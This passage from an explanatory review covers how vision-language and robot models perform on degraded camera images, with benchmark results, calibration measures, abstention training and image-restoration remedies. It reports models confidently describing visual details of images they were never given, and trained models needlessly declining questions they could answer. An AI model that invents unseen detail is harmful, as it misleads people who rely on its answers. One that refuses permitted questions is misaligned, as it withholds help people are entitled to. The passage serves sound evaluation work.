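Part of the score comes from drawing boxes around objects. A box counts only if its overlap with the correct box is at least 95% of the area that the two cover together. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and a model places an identical one 3 pixels to the side, the overlap is 97/103, or 94%, and the answer is marked wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 80.3% on multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the highest of the 16 models, but only 30.5% on locating a target. A deployer who needs an answer in words would care much more about the multiple-choice result.

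The test also limited every answer to 64 tokens, which a commercial model that reasons before it answers may use up before it reaches a conclusion. Wu and colleagues report no scores on clean images for these two models, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the models lost on the difficult images.

Commercial models did better at reading. Cheng and colleagues report that they led in overall robustness, with the best scoring above 0.90 on documents and similar material. Their index is

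CRI = ∛(clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention)

where retention is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under corruption. Suppose two models both keep 95% on average and 85% in the worst condition. If one has a clean accuracy of 95% and the other 70%, their indices are 0.92 and 0.83, although corruption affects them in exactly the same proportion. Some of the commercial lead may therefore reflect better reading of clean pages.

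Older comparisons suggest the opposite. GPT-4o lost an average of 8.3 points in the reduced version of MLLM-IC, more than any other model, and Latif found larger drops for Gemini than for the other models. None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, so deployers can't assume it has the strengths or weaknesses of earlier models.

### When a worse image raises the score

Models sometimes score higher on a degraded image than on the clean one. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* calls this effect the visual quality paradox. If the effect were reliable, a deployer could improve accuracy by slightly blurring or darkening every image.

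In VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher on corrupted MMMU-Pro images than on clean ones in 99 of the 133 settings. The average gain was only about half a point, or two to three of the 532 questions. The 99 gains are also not independent evidence, because all 133 comparisons use the same clean run. If the model happened to miss three borderline questions in that run, nearly every harmless corruption would appear to help.

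This model also gained the least from being given the MMMU-Pro images, so damaging them could lower its score only slightly. MiniGPT-4 in MLLM-IC is a more extreme example. It scored 27.7% on clean images and 28.3% on corrupted ones, but random guessing scores about the same on MMBench, so the increase probably has nothing to do with the images.

In VLM-RobustBench, changes such as slight dimming and faint noise raise scores by less than half a point averaged over all models, and Saxena and colleagues do not draw strong conclusions from these gains. Individual answers improve more often than the averages suggest. At the highest severity on MMBench, 1.8% of answers changed from wrong to right, and 6.3% from right to wrong. Some of the improvements may be real, for instance when blur hides a distracting detail, while others are lucky guesses.

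A deployer who sees a gain can check it on a separate half of the questions, just as they would check a worst-case drop. If the gain appears there too, it may still depend on the model and task, so the deployer has to repeat the test after every update.

### Possible causes of failure

Saxena and colleagues suggest that vision encoders are vulnerable to warping and resampling because of how they divide images into patches. In training, an encoder learns what patches of ordinary images look like. Warping rearranges the contents of patches so that they no longer match what the encoder learned, whereas noise, dimming and compression leave most edges in place. The benchmark doesn't test this hypothesis directly, because it measures answers rather than the encoder's vectors.

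Some of the benchmark's results limit this explanation. Rotation also moves edges into different patches, but it is not among the five worst corruptions for any model on MMBench. Adding a border shifts the whole picture relative to the grid of patches. A 10-pixel border can't have lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's score by more than 1.1 points, because the model's fifth-worst mild corruption lowered it by 1.1 and the border was not in the top five. Shifting a picture across the grid therefore seems to do little harm. If patches are the reason, the harm more likely comes from scrambling within a small area, which glass blur and elastic warping both cause.

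Loss of fine detail is a simpler explanation, and it is better supported for tasks that involve reading text. Pixelation and glass blur, which destroy the shapes of letters, were the most harmful corruptions in the pilot by Cheng and colleagues. Res-Bench found that higher resolution helps far more with text than with questions about the general scene. But lost detail does not readily explain why elastic warping, which bends shapes more than it erases them, lowered scores on MMBench by about 25 points.

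Fog and low contrast might also make the encoder's vectors for different patches more alike, so that the visual tokens carry less information about what is where. To test whether this causes wrong answers, an experimenter would have to restore the spread of the vectors artificially and check whether the model answers correctly again. Measuring a drop in spread would not be enough, since the drop could accompany the failure without causing it.

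Cheng and colleagues propose that corruption in images of charts and tables causes individual misreadings, which later reasoning amplifies. Their closest test of this uses systems in which one program extracts the text and a language model answers from that text alone, so corruption can affect the language model only through extraction errors or omissions. These systems were sensitive to extraction quality, as the explanation predicts, but this doesn't show that a VLM, which reads and reasons in one system, fails in the same way.

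A simple experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers could shift a sharp image by half a patch, which changes the contents of every patch without removing detail. They could also blur the original just enough to erase the smallest letters while leaving large shapes in the same patches. If accuracy fell only after the blur, the encoder's grid would be an unlikely cause, and a sharper camera would probably help more than a new encoder.

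## Answers that do not depend on the image

Suppose nine out of ten frames from the crossing show an empty kerb. A model that answers "no" to every frame is right 90% of the time in any weather, so its accuracy drop in fog is zero. Its visual gain is also zero, which reveals the problem in this extreme case. Real models are harder to judge because they use the image for some answers and their language prior for others, and the balance can shift as the image gets worse.

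### DriveBench

Xie and colleagues looked for this problem in driving scenes with DriveBench, a benchmark they released in January 2025. It covers 12 models, with 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The frames show only 200 different moments, each captured by six cameras, with one clean version of each picture and 15 versions with different corruptions. The models also received the same questions with completely black images.

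The multiple-choice perception questions ask whether a particular car or pedestrian is turning left, turning right or going ahead.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% on clean images, so the images contained much more information than GPT-4o used. People did clearly worse on corrupted images, while most models' scores barely changed. Without the human comparison, those stable scores would have looked like robustness to corruption.

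Accuracy dropped sharply without the image for the three models at the bottom of the table. Two of them scored well below the 33% expected from random guessing, possibly because they declined to answer, which counts as an error here. If so, the models with the largest drops responded most appropriately to the missing image.

#### What happened when the question named the corruption

Xie and colleagues then mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by asking about objects "in the snowy day". Some models replied that they could not determine the answer from the image. In fog, accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points for seven of nine models, because such replies also count as errors. The researchers conclude that these models have some awareness of the corruption but rarely mention it unprompted. In a car, the driver would then get no warning. NHTSA alleges a similar failure in Tesla's Full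 Self-Driving.

The mention of fog in the question alone may have caused some of the model's caution. A tester could check this by mentioning fog in questions about clear images. If the model declines to answer as often as it does with foggy images, its refusals depend on the word rather than the image.

Recognising a corruption also doesn't guarantee a better answer. LLaVA-1.5-13B identified the type of motion blur in about 80% of cases when asked directly, yet it still answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. GPT-4o sometimes treated the corruption as evidence and inferred from motion blur that the car was driving fast.

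#### How much the study proves

In the source data, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own future movement were "going straight". Xie and colleagues rebalanced their sample, but LLaVA-1.5-13B still scored 50% on perception by always giving the same answer. The fair baseline for these questions is therefore 50% rather than 33%, and GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher with the image. Many questions also name the camera and the object's position in the frame, which can help a model guess.

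The choice of questions may have inflated the result for GPT-4o. The researchers favoured items that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, to ensure that a single frame contained enough evidence. If GPT-4o guessed some of these correctly, the selection kept questions that suit its guesses.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, scored the answers to open questions. In one multiple-choice example, it gave 75 out of 100 both to an answer based on the clean image and to one that Qwen2-VL-72B had made up without the image. The human comparison covers only 15 of the 200 moments. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The black-image comparison is still worth copying, because it revealed a problem that the corruption scores did not show.

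### Newer driving tests

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under simulated glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. The table shows percentage accuracy on two of the paper's four question sets. DrivingVQA comes from French driving theory tests, and NuScenes-QA asks about the number, type and position of objects.

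| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare | NuScenes-QA, clean | NuScenes-QA, glare | NuScenes-QA, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 |

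Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on NuScenes-QA by 12.6 points, but the same kind of glare appeared harmless on DrivingVQA. A model can probably answer many theory questions from knowledge of traffic rules, but it has to see a particular street to count the cars in it. Such drops also show that newer models use the image when a question requires it.

DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained specifically for driving questions, scored slightly higher on NuScenes-QA images with glare or fog than on clean ones. The gains are small for a test of 1,117 questions and may be due to chance. But because strong glare did not lower its score on questions about objects, the model needs to be tested on black images before anyone calls it robust.

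Some driving questions do not test vision. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving model from the Qwen family, criticises existing question sets because the picture alone does not support many of their reference answers. Fog cannot reduce a model's ability to answer such questions, so including them makes the measured drop in accuracy smaller.

### Changes that average accuracy hides

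*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces BENCH-C, a benchmark for examining how image corruption affects individual answers. It contains 849 multiple-choice questions and applies 19 corruptions at five severities. The researchers recorded the probability that each of 13 models gave to every option, with the clean image and with each corrupted one.

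Let *p* be the probability of the option the model chose. The confidence error is

*C* = 1 − *p* if the answer is right, and *C* = *p* if it is wrong

An answer given with 90% confidence has an error of 0.1 if it is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. The table shows the average change in *C* for the four possible outcomes.

| With the clean image | With the corrupted image | Share of cases | Change in *C* |
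|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | +0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | +0.679 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | −0.516 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 |

Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points, but 16.9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Sui and colleagues stress that an answer can also stay right while the model gives it a lower probability, though the average drop in such cases was only 1.9 percentage points.

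The second row is more worrying. When an answer changes from right to wrong, the change in *C* equals the new *p* minus the old 1 − *p*. The old 1 − *p* can't be negative, so the models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of at least 68%. A rule that rejects answers below 50% would still have accepted wrong answers accounting for most of that probability.

As on RoboStressBench, the less accurate model had the smaller drop. Falcon2 lost 4.0 points on the corrupted images, falling from 44.1% to 40.1%, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 11.5, falling from 66.7% to 55.2%.

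These shares don't predict how often answers would change in the field, because Sui and colleagues selected from 4,000 questions only those on which corruption changed the answers of three small models. The probabilities are also raw model outputs that nobody has adjusted to match actual accuracy. Repeating the analysis on a commercial model whose probabilities are unavailable would mean asking each question many times and counting the answers.

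### Confidence in a bad image

The evidence so far suggests that a model's confidence often does not fall when the image becomes unreliable, so a deployer who accepts only confident answers may still accept unreliable ones.

Mammen and colleagues report the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group *m*) · |accuracy of *m* − confidence of *m*|

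Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error on NuScenes-QA rose from 49.5 points on clean images to 63.4 under glare, while its accuracy fell by 12.6 points. If the model was overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence was its accuracy plus this error, so it would have risen slightly, from about 92% to 93%.

They also measured whether an uncertainty score could separate right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is scored as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means the score is no better than chance. On NuScenes-QA, glare lowered AUROC from 67.0% to 60.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7% to 52.1% for LLaVA-OneVision. With glare, it rose from 51.7% to 55.2% for Alpamayo. On DrivingVQA, AUROC was between 49% and 57% even on clean images, so a deployer could not have used the uncertainty score to pick out errors in any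 weather.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found that a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.6% of questions about ordinary photographs correctly, with a confidence of about 99.9% whether it was right or wrong. Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in the answer, which partly measure how natural the wording is. The study did not measure how confidence changes with blur. But if confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong answers on sharp images, no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones on blurred images.

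### Invented detail

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With additional instructions of the kind testers often use, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. The invented details included number plates and expiry dates.

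Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six established benchmarks. Four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. These figures are less alarming than they sound because they include correct guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with the image and 50% by guessing without it keeps 62.5% of its accuracy. Visual gain partly avoids this problem by reporting the difference in percentage points.

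The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image without supplying the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model reported diseases more often overall, frequently heart attacks and melanoma. A model that can make out little in a noisy X-ray may therefore invent diseases as well as miss real ones.

These rates do not apply directly to degraded images, which still contain some visual information. DriveBench gives a few examples of answers to such images. With simulated water splashes on the lens, most of the answers that Xie and colleagues show mention traffic signals and pedestrians that are not visible in the images.

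#### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

A model's written reasoning does not prove that it used the image. Asadi and colleagues ran their benchmark tests in reasoning mode where it was available, and the reasoning steps written without an image were not noticeably different from those written with one. They also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. Without access to any images, it outscored the leading VLMs and, on average, radiologists on the benchmark's held-out test, and it wrote plausible visual explanations. A reviewer who reads "the left edge of the lung is sharply outlined" therefore still has to check that claim against the X-ray.

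### Getting a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested 1,000 questions with four images each: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same subject area and a wrong one from another area. When the image did not support the question, ten unmodified models answered as if it did 45% to 88% of the time. The true rates are probably lower, because the automatic judge flagged more such answers than people did in a sample of 420.

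They then trained the models to decline when the image was black or wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were:

| Image | Unwanted behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other area | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same area | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

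Training made the model much more cautious, but the model also began to refuse questions it should have answered, as the last row shows. These needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, so a deployer would have to test the exact version in use.

Prompting can reduce unsupported answers without training, but it makes the model decline more valid questions than training does. In a smaller test, an instruction to abstain when necessary reduced unsupported answers from 44.7% to 7.0%, but the model then declined 38.0% of the valid questions. An instruction to answer directly raised unsupported answers to 89.9%. Developers often add such an instruction to keep answers short, and it may remove the only warning that users would get.

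Fine-tuning can also make a model answer questions that the image doesn't support. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model only on valid images with correct answers, it answered 96.4% of the unsupported questions. A city that fine-tunes a model on well-labelled, clear frames from its own crossings could therefore make it less likely to answer that it can't see.

Blur made the trained model refuse to answer more often. For one version, refusals rose from 22.2% on sharp images to 74.8% on blurred ones. Whether that is a success depends on how many of the blurred images still showed the answer, which the refusal rate does not measure.

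### Four checks for a tester

The black-image check comes first because it takes little effort. The tester replaces each image with a black one of the same size and changes nothing else. The prompt must not mention that the image is missing, because that would make the test underestimate how much the model can answer from text. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to guess without an image, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when they simply left the image out.

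Passing this check is not enough. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to decline only on black images did so every time, yet it answered 91.6% of the questions about wrong images. A black image is also not always the worst case. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, define the misleading effect of a damaged input as

*M* = *A*(input missing) − *A*(input damaged)

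If *M* is positive, the model would do better without the damaged input. For images, this is the same as a relative corruption error above 100%. If *M* is positive in fog, the city should withhold the picture or ignore the answer.

For the swapped-image check, the tester asks the same question about two frames with opposite answers. At the crossing, one frame shows the volunteer at the kerb and the other shows the kerb empty, both at the same visibility. The model passes only if it answers both correctly. Suppose it can make out the kerb in 95% of frames in clear air and 30% in fog, and answers "no" whenever it can't. If a tenth of the ordinary frames show someone waiting, fog lowers its overall accuracy on ordinary frames from 99.5% to 93.0%, but its score on the pairs from 95% to 30%.

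A second kind of swap uses an unrelated picture, such as the inside of a bus depot, and the model should point out the mismatch. This also tests how the model handles a practical fault, in which a server attaches the wrong camera's image to a question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats agreement only as indirect evidence that the model ignored the image. A model can give the same answer twice because it guessed correctly without the image and used the image when it had it.

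The third check uses questions for which the model's likely answer without the image is wrong. The black-image run shows what that answer is. If it is usually "no", the tester would focus on frames with a person waiting. For medicine labels, the tester would include unusual strengths. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) does this for driving by using scenes where the correct action differs between countries, such as turning right at a red light, so a model cannot rely on one general rule.

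Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Three models guessing at random among five options would have removed 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). Any of the three models used for filtering would score zero on the remaining questions if it always repeated the answer it gave without the image. The remaining questions can help test whether a model can override its prior, but they do not measure overall accuracy.

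False statements also test whether a model's answer depends on the image. Erol asked two models whether an object clearly in the picture was absent. On one set of photographs, the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2 agreed every time, while the compressed Qwen model agreed 14% of the time.

The last check allows the answer "I can't tell" and gives it a score. One simple rule awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*λ* for a wrong answer, where *λ* reflects the harm of an error compared with the benefit of a right answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 50% for *λ* = 1 and 75% for *λ* = 3. Suppose two models each receive 100 foggy frames:

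| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *λ* = 0 | Score at *λ* = 1 | Score at *λ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 35 |

Plain accuracy corresponds to *λ* = 0 and favours model A. Model B is better once the penalty for an error exceeds 1.25 times the credit for a right answer. A separate detector could also determine when the system declines to answer, and the tester can score the whole system by the same rule.

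Declining must also count against a model, because one that refuses every frame scores zero and would beat model A at any *λ* above 3. The tester should therefore ask several people who don't know where the volunteer stood whether each frame shows enough to answer. Declining is the right response only when they say it doesn't. If 40 of model B's 45 refusals fall on unreadable frames, most of its refusals are correct. But if 40 fall on readable ones, the crossing will needlessly run on its fixed timer for much of the morning.

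## Restoring the image or training the model to tolerate it

If tests show that a model makes too many mistakes at the foggy crossing, the city can improve the image, the model or both. From the least to the most intrusive, its options are to:

1. change the camera, its settings or the compression
2. restore the image, which means processing it to bring it closer to the clean one before the model uses it
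3. adjust the model automatically during use
4. retrain the model
5. add another kind of sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera

Published results for restoration and retraining often look impressive, so the city should check whether each remedy helps with degradations that its training did not include, how much it worsens performance on clean images, and whether anyone has tested it on images from a degraded camera or on a real robot.

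### Improving the image at the source

Improving the picture at the camera helps every model, adds no computing time and requires no access to the model's weights. The city might shorten the exposure, heat the window in front of the lens to prevent condensation, send a crop of the kerb instead of the whole frame, or move the camera closer. In the earlier fog example, placing the camera 20 metres from the man instead of 50 would more than triple the contrast between his coat and the wall.

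This is the only remedy, apart from adding another sensor, that gives the system more information about the street. A restorer or a retrained model can only use what the camera recorded.

### A restorer for robots

*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT). CRT sits between a robot's camera and the vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls the robot, and it leaves the VLA's weights unchanged.

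To train it, they recorded one successful run of each of 60 simulated tasks for robot arms, 10 from a collection called LIBERO and 50 from another called Meta-World. A program damaged the frames, which produced 48,660 pairs of clean and damaged images, and a separate CRT for each collection learned to turn the damaged version back into the clean one. Training minimised the sum

*L* = 10 · *L*₁ + *L*_SSIM + 0.05 · *L*_adv

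*L*₁ is the average difference between restored and clean pixels. *L*_SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas. *L*_adv comes from a second network trained to distinguish restored images from clean ones, and rises when that network succeeds. Training on pixel differences alone tends to produce blurry pictures, so *L*_adv is included to push the CRT towards sharp, realistic ones.

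The table shows the percentage of tasks that two VLAs completed without and with the CRT. π0.5 is a large model from Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA is much smaller.

| Image | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
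| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

With π0.5, the CRT almost completely undid the effect of the black lines. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues also count Gaussian noise as a case of recovery, but success under that noise fell from 87% to 79% with the CRT. π0.5 already performed well under noise of this strength, so there was little to recover.

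SmolVLA lost 10 or 11 points on clean images. The researchers suggest that smaller models tolerate the slight changes made by the restorer less well, and propose switching it on only when a detector finds damage. A deployer can work out whether leaving it on would pay. If restoration costs *c* points on clean images and gains *g* points on degraded ones, it raises average success only when the share of degraded runs exceeds

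*c* / (*c* + *g*)

For SmolVLA on Meta-World with lines over 20% of the image, that share is 11/(11 + 21.4), or 34%. For π0.5 with water drops, it is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

The result for the black square is hard to generalise. The square hides the middle of the picture, where the robot usually works, so the CRT has no information about what is behind it. It has to fill the gap with what such scenes normally contain, which it learned from the same tasks in the same simulator. In a real kitchen where somebody has moved the cup, the restored image might show the cup in its usual place.

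The CRT is fast enough for a robot. It runs in 10 to 50 milliseconds and uses about 1 gigabyte of graphics memory, while the VLAs take hundreds of milliseconds. But the tests used the same five types of damage as the training, and all took place in simulation, so they don't show how the CRT would handle fog, motion blur or a real drop of water.

### A model that redraws its own input

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, built the restorer into the VLM. They started from BAGEL, an open model that can both generate images and answer questions about them, and trained it in three stages.

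In the first stage, BAGEL learned to repair images from 750,000 pairs of damaged and clean ones. The training program converts the clean image into a compact list of numbers *z* and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*z*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · *z* + *t* · *ε*, with *t* between 0 and 1

The model receives this mixture and the damaged image, and learns to predict the noise. To repair a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in 50 steps, using the damaged image as a guide.

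The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at repairing the same image, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. One part of the score measures structure, as in the CRT. The other measures meaning:

*R* = exp(−5 · (1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the similarity between the vectors that a small, fixed vision encoder computes for the repaired and clean images. A similarity of 1 gives the maximum reward of 1, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.61. In the third stage, the model learns to answer questions from the damaged and repaired images together, with written reasoning.

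Robust-U1 scored 0.740 overall on R-Bench, a test set of realistically degraded images, compared with 0.577 for BAGEL. About 70% of that gain comes from captions scored by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 65% to 71%.

Tang and colleagues also added corruptions to three ordinary question sets. The table shows accuracy on clean images and at the strongest setting.

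| Question set | BAGEL | Loss | Robust-U1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 81.9% → 78.5% | 3.4 | 84.8% → 83.2% | 1.6 |
| MMStar | 66.1% → 59.6% | 6.5 | 67.2% → 63.9% | 3.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.8% → 63.1% | 5.6 | 72.8% → 67.5% | 5.4 |

Robust-U1 roughly halved the loss on the first two sets. On RealWorldQA it lost almost as much as BAGEL and stayed ahead mainly because it was already better on clean images. The repair step did not reduce accuracy on clean R-Bench images either, where the score was 0.782 without it and 0.787 with it.

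Repairing images slows the response. A standard model answered in 1.8 seconds, while Robust-U1 took 55. A variant that repairs an image only after detecting damage averaged 24.6 seconds and scored 0.708. Repair also needs up to 33 gigabytes of graphics memory, and training took 2,144 GPU-hours. A 55-second delay is too long for the crossing, any moving robot or a conversation with a blind user, but it could be acceptable for an archive that describes old photographs overnight.

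The first stage used the ImageNet-C corruptions, including noise, fog and JPEG compression, so the tests probably covered many kinds of damage the model had already seen. The tests did not use images from a camera at a working site.

### Why a sharper image can mislead

Restoration cannot add information about the particular scene. If *S* is the scene, *D* the degraded image and *R* the restored one, and the restorer receives only *D*, then

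*I*(*S*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A restorer can still help by putting the surviving information into a form that the model handles better, for example by removing grain that the vision encoder did not meet in training. Everything else that it adds comes from its knowledge of typical images.

Suppose a blurred digit on a medicine label has a 60% chance of being a 6 and a 40% chance of being an 8. A restorer that minimises squared pixel error produces a blend of the two, which looks smudged. If training also rewards realistic images, a sharp 6 scores better than the smudge. The restored image then shows a clear digit, as with a generative codec, but that digit is wrong in 40% of cases.

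Tang and colleagues describe three kinds of invented content: an object that was not there, such as a face in place of a blurry circle; a wrong property, such as a red car shown as blue; and false precision, such as a clear but made-up number on an unreadable licence plate.

A better-looking picture may not improve the answers, even when it contains no invented objects. The first training stage of Robust-U1 raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the repaired images from 14.4 to 20.9 decibels, cutting the squared error by almost 80%, but the R-Bench score rose only from 0.577 to 0.597. Reinforcement learning then added about 0.6 decibels and raised the score to 0.662. Tang and colleagues report a larger jump, to 0.724 or more, but those models also had the third stage's reasoning training. The figures without that training still support their conclusion that restoration has to preserve what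 the questions depend on.

They also placed four existing restorers in front of another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored 0.551 on R-Bench with a general-purpose restorer, 0.546 with a denoiser, 0.537 with a dehazer and 0.458 with a deblurrer. The comparison doesn't include the model's score without a restorer. The standard model in the timing test scored 0.620, and if that was also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all four restorers lowered its score. Any test of a restorer should therefore include the unrestored images.

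Keeping the original image also helps in deployment. Robust-U1 reasons from both the original and the restored image, so it may detect conflicts between them. For digits, names and doses, it is safer to accept a reading from a restored image only if another source confirms it.

### Adjustment during use

A system can also adapt to fog or an ageing camera while it runs, without anyone labelling the new images. One common method changes a few of the model's weights so that its answers become more certain. It minimises the entropy

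*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* · ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to answer *i*. A model that gives two answers 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one that gives them 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33.

This works if the model already favours the right answer, but if it favours a wrong one, the update makes it more confident in that mistake. That is a real risk, because models in the BENCH-C tests were fairly confident on average in their new wrong answers. A long morning of empty kerbs could also teach the model to answer "no" every time, and each update leaves the city running an untested model.

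Changing the image during use avoids that last problem. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an existing method of this kind, BYOVLA, on π0, an earlier model from the makers of π0.5. BYOVLA looks for irrelevant parts of the picture that influence the robot's movements and paints over them. Average success across six simulated camera faults rose from 62.6% to 66.6%. Success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 43.1%, but success under colour changes fell from 61.7% to 54.2%. The method also took about 50 times as long as a retrained model, or more than nine minutes for a whole task that the retrained model finished in 11 seconds.

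### Training a vision-language model

Adversarial training does not seem to be an easy way to make models tolerate degraded images. On R-Bench, three adversarially trained models scored between 0.18 and 0.37, while four ordinary ones scored between 0.46 and 0.58. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in other ways, but it is consistent with the losses in fog and low contrast described earlier.

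#### Describing the damage first

Robust-R1, an earlier project led by the same first author as Robust-U1, trains a model on written examples of reasoning about image damage. The model first names each degradation and estimates its strength. It then describes how the damage affects the image's content, reasons about the question with that in mind, and answers.

Tang and colleagues report an R-Bench score of 0.502 for Robust-R1, compared with 0.485 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an ordinary small model. On MMMB, Robust-R1's accuracy fell from 81.4% on clean images to 75.4% on the most degraded ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell from 80.6% to 74.5%. Robust-R1 was slightly more accurate at every level of damage but no more robust, since both models lost about 6 points.

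One example suggests why. Robust-R1 was asked which way a car was heading in a dark, compressed picture. It correctly identified the darkness and JPEG compression and described the direction as not immediately clear, but then answered that the car was going straight, when it was turning left. Describing the degradation cannot restore the missing detail, and here it did not prevent a plausible default answer. The description would still give a person who reads the full answer a reason to doubt the conclusion.

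#### Latent denoising

The latent denoising method of Parikh and colleagues damages the model's internal representation of the image rather than the image's pixels. During training, it masks some of this representation and adds random noise to some of it. The model must learn to recover the undamaged version as well as answer questions, so it has to infer weak or missing parts of the picture from the parts around them.

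The damage does not imitate any particular camera fault, so the training does not tie the model to one kind of noise or fog. The improvement on corrupted images mentioned earlier is therefore encouraging for the first of the three questions, but is weaker evidence about the third because the corruptions were simulated.

### Training a robot to ignore camera faults

The simplest way to retrain a robot to tolerate degraded images is to add random corruptions to the training images and keep the demonstrated movements unchanged, because noise in the image of a cup doesn't change where the cup is or how the arm should move.

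Guo and colleagues refined this idea in RobustVLA, which retrains π0 with three terms:

*L* = *L*(*o*, *a*) + *L*(*ω*(*o*), *a*) + *L*(*o*, *a* + *δ*)

*L*(*o*, *a*) measures how badly the model reproduces the demonstrated movement *a* from the observation *o*. In the second term, *ω*(*o*) is the same observation after a corruption, and the program also adds small adversarial changes to its pixels. In the third term, *δ* is a small error in the movement, chosen to make the loss as large as possible. This prepares the robot for an arm that does not move exactly as instructed.

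The program does not choose corruptions at random. At training step *n*, it picks the corruption *i* with the highest value of

*rᵢ* + √(ln *n* / *nᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is how much that corruption raises the loss and *nᵢ* is how often the program has used it. At step 1,000, a corruption used 10 times gets a bonus of 0.83 and one used 500 times gets 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the most harmful corruptions but still returns to neglected ones.

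The table gives the success rates on LIBERO, in per cent.

| Camera fault | π0 | π0 with random corruptions in training | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Blur | 93.7 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
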